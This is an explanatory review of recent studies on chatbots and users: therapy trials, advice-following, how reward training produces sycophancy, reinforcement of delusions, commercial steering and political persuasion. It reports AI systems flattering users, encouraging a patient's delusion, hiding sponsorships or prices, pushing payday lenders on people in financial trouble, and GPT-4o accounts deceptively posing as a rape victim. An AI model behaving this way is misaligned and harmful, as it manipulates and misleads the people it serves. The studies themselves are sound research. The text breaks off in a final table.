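A 2026 trial by Schoshani and colleagues compared a conversational AI program with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. The participants were university students in psychological distress, who were assessed after 12 weeks of treatment or waiting and again three months after treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who had used the AI were less anxious at 12 weeks than those in group therapy. The researchers still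 saw the program mainly as an addition to other care or as early help, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

A chatbot may not need to be designed for therapy to reduce depression. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only answered questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, with no clear difference between the two. But with about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the therapy chatbot may still have been somewhat better.

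Pooled results from chatbot trials are weaker than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations and had no clear effect on anxiety. Under a more cautious calculation, the effect on depression could have been zero. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias, and few trials followed people for more than three months.

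Another pooled analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a larger effect on depression (0.40 standard deviations across ten trials) but almost none on anxiety. The size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the comparison group. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, chatbots did better than passive comparisons such as waiting lists but not reliably better than other conversational programs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from receiving attention, putting a problem into words or expecting to feel better.

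Longer trials have produced conflicting results. Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. gentic.news' *AI Chatbot Improves Mexican Women's Mental Health by 0.3 SD in RCT* reports a clear improvement over six months, with no increase in severe cases, but that article is AI-generated, so its figures are weak evidence.

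### Following a chatbot's advice

Many people ask a general chatbot for advice instead of using a therapy program. To test the effect of a single conversation of this kind, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

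Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Some of the 75.6% would have done the same thing anyway, and others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so the figure does not show how many people changed their behaviour because of the chatbot.

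People were not much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that another language model rated as high-stakes. Of the people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice brought no lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same. Those who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who did not, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

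In Luettgau and colleagues' study, a filter and a later manual check identified potentially harmful content in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and the filter stopped these from reaching participants. Medical questions may be riskier than the everyday problems participants mostly asked about, which require less technical knowledge. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a test in which physicians rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers to patients' questions as unsafe.

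Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot gave poor reasons for it.

When researchers measured behaviour instead of asking about it, they found no clear effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

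| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Based on the reported statistics, ChatGPT's advice could have done anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. People still found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

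The effect may have been small partly because the chatbot adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it named an amount in conversation, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. By contrast, the AI in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was instructed to increase donations and succeeded.

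### How training produces sycophancy

A reward model can turn people's slight preference for agreeable replies into strong sycophancy. It learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to give each reply a score. If two replies have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)).

If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score that reply about 0.4 points higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Without limits on this training, the chatbot would learn to give the agreeable reply almost every time, even though people preferred it only 60% of the time. Developers normally limit how far the training can change the chatbot, which weakens this effect, but the reward model still scores agreeable replies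 higher.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

Sycophancy is common in other models too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side 51% of the time on Reddit posts where people had asked whether they were in the wrong and the forum had decided that they were. In one case, The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

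Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which could make any chatbot look agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that their results on the forum's posts also held when they used other people's judgements. In the donation experiment, the chatbot affirmed what the person was doing or planned to do in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers given similar instructions. Chatbots therefore seem more sycophantic than people, but how much more depends on which people they are compared with.

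Agreeable advice can still be good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts rated language models' advice on well-being above the most popular answers on Reddit. Someone who blames themselves for everything may need reassurance. The danger is that users cannot tell whether a chatbot agrees with them because they are right or because it agrees with nearly everyone.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people in a conflict. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it did not.

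People whose chatbot had endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was 0.49 points (about 10%) lower. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Replies that endorsed their actions reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. The effect may have been larger because people change their minds more easily about an imagined conflict than a real one.

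The researchers also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers did not check whether participants later made up with the other person.

Participants rated the advice that made them less willing to apologise as higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a human lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

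The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. Disapproval may have made people more willing to apologise than if they had received no advice. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

In a later experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that disapproval may account for much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

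### Three weeks of agreement

The main study of repeated sycophancy is Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports five experiments with 3,075 Americans. The first two showed that people look mainly to friends and family for understanding and reassurance, and that a sycophantic chatbot provides more of both than a neutral one.

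In the third experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of these chatbots and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

The fourth experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

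| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social contact (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot (points) | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The scale measured whom people felt inclined to ask, not whom they asked.

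Satisfaction with social contact fell even though people spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot makes ordinary conversations seem worse by comparison. In support of this, satisfaction was lower among people who felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling, so people already disappointed with their friends may have valued the chatbot more.

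These effects are small, about 0.2 SD, and are differences between two chatbots, not between using a chatbot and using none. The researchers also chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, so sycophancy was more likely to do harm than in a typical conversation. On the other hand, the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, and three weeks is short compared with ordinary use. The paper's title includes the claim that human interaction feels more effortful "over time", but the result on effort comes from a single conversation.

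The sycophantic chatbot did not improve people's emotional well-being compared with the other two. Similarly, warmth had no lasting benefit in the companion trial by Kirk and colleagues. People still tended to prefer the sycophantic chatbot. In the fifth experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful.

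### Can a chatbot reinforce delusions?

News reports and clinicians have described people who developed delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them) while using a chatbot intensively. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose that user and chatbot can reinforce each other.

The process might begin when someone suggests to a chatbot that a song on the radio contains a message for them. A sycophantic chatbot treats the idea as plausible and offers possible meanings. The person takes this as independent confirmation and describes the message with more certainty. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply may go further. The chatbot's memory feature could carry the idea into later conversations. Someone who withdraws from friends will also have fewer people to question it.

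Researchers have measured parts of this process in healthy people. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), a chatbot mirrored participants' mood while staying more positive overall, and the participants gradually adopted its positive tone. That loop was helpful, and the study was not about delusions. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories also show that a chatbot can weaken a false belief by arguing against it, although their participants were not psychiatric patients.

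The clinical evidence consists mainly of individual cases. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat records, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her, "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later.

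The records are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced the belief, but they do not show that it caused the illness. The woman had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily, so nobody can tell from her case alone what would have happened without the chatbot.

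In other cases, too, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the illness. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep less, talk more and start spending whole nights with a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom of the illness as well as a possible cause. Journalists and doctors are also more likely to report a case if a chatbot was involved. Chatbots have over a billion users, so some people will become ill while using one by coincidence. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of people had clinically meaningful increases in depression or anxiety within weeks, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

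OpenAI has published the closest thing to a prevalence estimate. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

Many of the people OpenAI counted may already have been ill, so this figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one adult in 222 has schizophrenia, which would be about 3.6 million people in a group of 800 million adults. Even so, a chatbot that encourages the delusions of someone who is already ill could worsen the illness or delay treatment.

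According to SmarterArticles, a review of 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health concluded that it is unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users. Researchers could learn more by comparing people who develop psychosis with similar people who do not, using chat records from before the first symptoms. They would still need to separate the chatbot's influence from changes in behaviour that come before a diagnosis.

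Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

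## Can a company's chatbot steer its customers?

A chatbot can strongly affect what people choose to buy. When researchers instructed chatbots to promote certain books, 61% of people picked a promoted book, compared with 22% of those using a search page that listed such books first. Fewer than one person in four noticed any bias, and labelling the books as sponsored made no clear difference. OpenAI says that advertising in ChatGPT works differently because the advertisements appear below the answer and do not affect it. The experiments on sponsored recommendations covered only single sessions, so the effect on regular customers is unknown.

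### Where a conversation can tilt

Someone who contacts their phone company about a high bill wants to pay less. The company may want to sell them a bigger plan, stop them from cancelling or get them to drop the complaint. Both sides often gain from a quick solution, since a satisfied customer is more likely to stay. When their interests conflict, the company can put its own preference into the chatbot's system prompt.

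A chatbot can steer customers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulation in which a shopping agent asked simulated shoppers about their needs before they chose between two products. The shoppers did worse when the agent had instructions not to ask about an important feature of the unsponsored product. Giving the agent a mild incentive to favour the sponsor had no effect. The researchers invented the shoppers' preferences, so the simulation shows how such steering could work but not how well it would work on people.

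*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as travel agents. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the booking site a commission. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost roughly half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

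The order of the options seems to matter less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the source of the book figures above, one version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. About 27% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

A chatbot can also leave out information. Wu and colleagues had customers ask to book a particular unsponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in about nine out of ten trials. When models did this, they often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 omitted it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time, even though Claude had been fairly reluctant to recommend the expensive flight in the first test. Qwen 3 Next hid the price in about a quarter of cases.

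A customer's apparent wealth affects how often a model recommends an expensive option. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of them new. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight about 90% of the time to customers with $200,000 and 10% to 15% of the time to those with $500. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference.

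The models do not always protect poorer customers. In another test, the system prompt contained an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted these lenders in all 200 conversations with people in financial trouble.

These tests measured what models wrote, not what customers did, and the exact rates are uncertain. When Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 flight recommendations, the models labelled 47%, 65% and 71% of them as sponsored.

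### Earlier experiments on getting a yes

If the customer refuses, the chatbot can accept the answer or keep trying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, tested a persistent chatbot that followed a fixed plan and reused sentences from human conversations. It asked 790 people to donate some or all of their $2 payment to Save the Children. If someone did not agree, it tried another appeal, such as an emotional argument or a personal story, until it ran out. Once someone agreed, it asked for more. About 45% donated, compared with 54% in an earlier study with human persuaders. Today's models are much better at persuading people to donate, judging by their results against professional fundraisers.

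The researchers called the chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", but the label hardly affected whether people thought it was human. About 36% of those who saw the word "bot" thought so, as did 34% of those who did not. People who took Jessie for a human were more likely to donate, especially if it had asked personal questions, such as whether they had children. However, the researchers randomised the label and not the belief. A conversation that someone found moving may have made them both donate and think that Jessie was human.

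Persistence could also lead people to realise that they were talking to a chatbot. One participant decided that Jessie was a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly".

In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) studied a request that customers often get after a service chat. Participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot answered, then asked them to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. In some conversations it called itself Alex, made small talk and responded to the customer's mood. In some it asked for a quick star rating before the questionnaire. This tactic is called the foot in the door, and it works because people who grant a small request often feel they should grant a larger one.

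| Version of the chatbot | Agreed to the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Plain | 63% |
| Star rating first | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% |
| Human-like, with star rating first | 95% |

The evidence for the human-like style is better than the evidence for the star rating. Adam and colleagues left out 22 people who had refused to give a rating, all of whom must have come from the two groups that the chatbot had asked for one. The final sample had 153 people. If they were evenly divided between the four versions, and if the 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, about 67% of those asked for a rating would have agreed to the questionnaire, compared with an average of 74% in the two groups that were not asked. Agreeing also only meant clicking "yes", because the conversation ended there.

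### Choosing a book

In the book experiments they ran in early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro told 2,012 regular e-book readers that they would receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored.

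| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

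Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that the chatbot had actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. Only 22% noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a label, and 15% did when it hid its aim. Those who noticed bias could usually name the right book.

Instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books made people much more likely to choose one. Without that instruction, people who talked to a chatbot were not much more likely to choose a sponsored book than people who searched. The five models did not clearly differ in how well they carried out the instruction.

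The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and they often attached warnings to the others or described them flatly. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot was most negative about the alternatives, although this is only a correlation.

After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest in the promoted books. But most people took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so they probably didn't care much which one they had picked. It may be harder to steer choices people care more about, such as a sofa or a pension.

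### Labels, warnings and what customers can ask for

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning. This difference could be due to chance, since the reported margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but the trial rules out that they solve the problem.

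People can also notice the steering and still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 subtly promoted one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other one. The promotion still affected the choices of the 61% who noticed it, though less than it affected the choices of those who did not.

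Warning people when a chatbot tries to steer them may work better than a label. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation, and when it detected steering, a cartoon dog barked and named the suspected tactic.

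People went along with the steering 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time with these warnings. When they had to write a reply to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not clearly differ from either. A briefing beforehand did not clearly help. The warnings didn't make people report more steering, and 80% of all participants never reported any. Each group had only about 30 people. Only two of the ten steering attempts promoted a brand, and the others included flattery and invented memories, so the result may not carry over to shopping.

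Customers could also change what they ask for. When Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's message, telling the model to make a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable flight, recommendations of sponsored flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten models. Telling the model to pick the cheapest without making a table lowered the rate to 2.4%, so the table may have contributed little. Picking the cheapest is also a poor rule for a customer who cares about quality as well as price.

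### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. A separate system selects the advertisement based on the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, on past chats and memories. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked on it but do not see the conversation.

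OpenAI does not accept political advertising or place advertisements near conversations about health or politics. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan can avoid advertisements by accepting a lower message limit.

OpenAI has changed some of its rules for advertisements in ChatGPT since the launch. In February, ChatGPT showed no advertisements to logged-out users or after a generated image, and it showed the most relevant advertiser first, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Logged-out users can now see advertisements, and OpenAI is testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI also lists advertisers' bids among the factors that decide which advertisement comes first.

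A labelled advertisement of this kind does not change the chatbot's answer, so a customer can ignore the advertisement and still use the recommendation. In a tilted answer, the payment changes the recommendation itself. A "Sponsored" label then shows that someone paid, but not what the chatbot left out about the other products. The gap between 27% and 61% in the book experiments suggests how much this matters, although a book at the top of a list is not quite the same as an advertisement below an answer.

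OpenAI says that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers and that the model does not see the advertisements unless a user shares one with it. Outsiders could partly check this by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without advertisements, though this would miss a slant that affected all accounts equally. Even if advertisers do not influence the answers, an advertisement that draws on the conversation can reach people just as they are about to decide, and some of their trust in the answer may carry over to the advertisement.

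People may not welcome advertisements in any form. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Such a small sample is weak evidence of wider opinion.

### Regular customers

Repeated steering can cost a customer money even if it has no lasting effect on their opinions, because every purchase is a new decision. Suppose someone makes 20 purchases a year through a chatbot. If hidden promotion raises the share of their purchases that are sponsored products from 27% to 41%, as in the book experiments, they will buy about three more sponsored products a year. If each costs $10 more than an equally good alternative, they will lose about $30 a year.

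The effect could grow if customers come to trust the chatbot, or shrink if its recommendations disappoint them. The book experiments give some idea of how people react when they learn which products a chatbot was promoting. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had promoted books. About a third had kept their book before the reveal, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, while in the search group it was 1.2 points. But giving up a book for a dollar is not the same as leaving a shop, and in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, a hidden political slant only slightly reduced people's willingness to keep using the chatbot.

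Real shops have tested chatbots for longer, but not to measure hidden promotion. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month experiment in 2023 with 44,614 customers of an international online retailer. Customers with a question before buying got either a chatbot or a message that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, and customers did not return more products or give worse ratings, which suggests they were content with many of the extra purchases. The retailer did not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from useful answers and how much from persuasion. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two consulted for it.

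*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) tested a chatbot's tone on 282 users of a travel-planning service over about five months. Users bought more subscriptions when the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic than when it had no instructions about tone. They also bought more when it was told to be neutral and expressionless, so enthusiasm alone cannot explain the increase.

No published trial seems to have followed customers of a biased shopping chatbot for months. Such a trial could randomly assign consenting customers to a neutral chatbot, one with labelled advertisements below its answers, or one that favours sponsored products. Sales records would show what people bought, whether they paid more than they needed to, and how often they returned products, complained or cancelled a subscription, while surveys could track their trust. Halfway through, the researchers could tell a random half of each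 group how the chatbot chose its recommendations and see who came back.

If 40% of customers normally buy again, the trial would need about 9,600 people in each of its three groups, or nearly 29,000 in total, to reliably detect a fall of 2 percentage points. A big retailer could run a trial of that size, since the 2023 experiment had more than 44,000 customers.

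## How much influence do chatbots have outside experiments?

Nobody has yet detected a large effect of chatbots on an election or on public opinion. Sceptics think the strong effects in trials depend on participants who have agreed to sit through a conversation, which few voters would do unpaid. Others reply that chatbots from a handful of companies already reach hundreds of millions of people, so a slight slant in them could matter more than a persuasive campaign chatbot that hardly anyone uses. Data on chatbot use support parts of both arguments.

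### Getting people to talk

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention in the first place, and that then changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Trials avoid the problem of getting attention because researchers pay participants for it.

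Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterms got few replies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, told reporters that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (OPB, 2026). By July the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts.

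Chen and colleagues assumed in their cost estimate that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. At that rate, 25,000 conversations would win over about 1,250 people. That many people could decide a close local race if they all lived in the same district, but they would make no visible difference to a national result. The true number may be lower, because the firm also describes its chatbots as a way of listening to voters, so some conversations may not have been meant to persuade anyone.

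### The missing effects

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and on social media and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of it but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had caused a late swing, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.

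This is decent evidence against a huge effect, but not much evidence about chatbots, because AI-made advertisements are static messages and the trials that worry people tested conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The campaign chatbots reached too few people to have a visible effect on the results, however persuasive they were. If every one of Vector Political's 25,000 conversations had changed a vote, that would have been about 0.025% of an electorate of 100 million.

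Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In its first report on operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads among real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures support Simon's point about attention, although the report could not include operations that went undetected.

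*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with more hesitation. Linch estimates that AI is more persuasive overall than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. This estimate is lower than the contests with expert debaters suggest, partly because Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. In the fundraising experiment, for example, the canvassers were competing over fractions of a pound, and people may decide differently about larger sums.

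Linch's review also describes a case in which a model did persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so the result is less certain than one from a completed trial. The result suggests that chatbots can also persuade people in ordinary life when those people have asked for an argument, but most people never post on such a forum.

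Tadepalli's conclusion covers only political and social media persuasion. In shopping, where customers start the conversation themselves, the chatbot at the online retailer raised sales by 16.3% in ordinary use. Getting people's attention is therefore mainly a problem for outsiders such as campaigns, and much less of a problem for a company that runs a chatbot people already use.

### How often politics comes up

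The best data on political use come from Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Its later report, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), gives figures for Election Day. Both cover the consumer version of Claude in the United States.

| Subject | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
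| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Not reported |

These are shares of conversations, and the shares of people are probably much higher. If the average user had 20 conversations in the September week, politics in the broad sense would have come up about once per user, and one user in 500 would have asked how to vote, assuming nobody asked twice. That week was also more than a month before the election, when many people had not yet thought about their ballot.

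Polls give a better idea of how many people use AI for politics. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September. About 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. That 10% represents about 27 million American adults, though AP-NORC describes it as few people. Some may not have carried out their plans, and the survey did not measure whether AI changed anyone's choice.

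In most political conversations, people ask for information. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that in April and May 2026, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. By its narrower definition, politics made up about half a percent of all conversations, about the same as home furnishing. Explanations can still influence readers. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people's views shifted after a slanted chatbot introduced them to an unfamiliar topic.

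Elections increase political use of chatbots. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations that were about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states whose primaries came later. Comparing the two groups, Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 20%. A general rise in political interest is unlikely to explain the difference, since it would have shown up in both groups, but eight states is a small sample.

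It is harder to tell how fast political use is growing from one election to the next. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* quotes an Anthropic report that put election-related activity at less than 0.5% of use in 2024, rising to just over 1% shortly before the vote. Those figures include businesses that build their own software on Claude, so they can't be compared with the 2026 figures. Claude did have more users during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election, according to Anthropic.

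Free Systems argues that even a small share of such heavy use can matter. Facebook executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did not settle whether Facebook affected elections.

### Reach and effect

A chatbot's effect on a whole electorate is the share of voters it reaches multiplied by its average effect on those voters. The table below applies this to the two effects that Velez and colleagues measured for basic income. The shares of voters are illustrative assumptions.

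| | Voters reached | Average effect (points) | Change in the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 1% | 21 | 0.21 |
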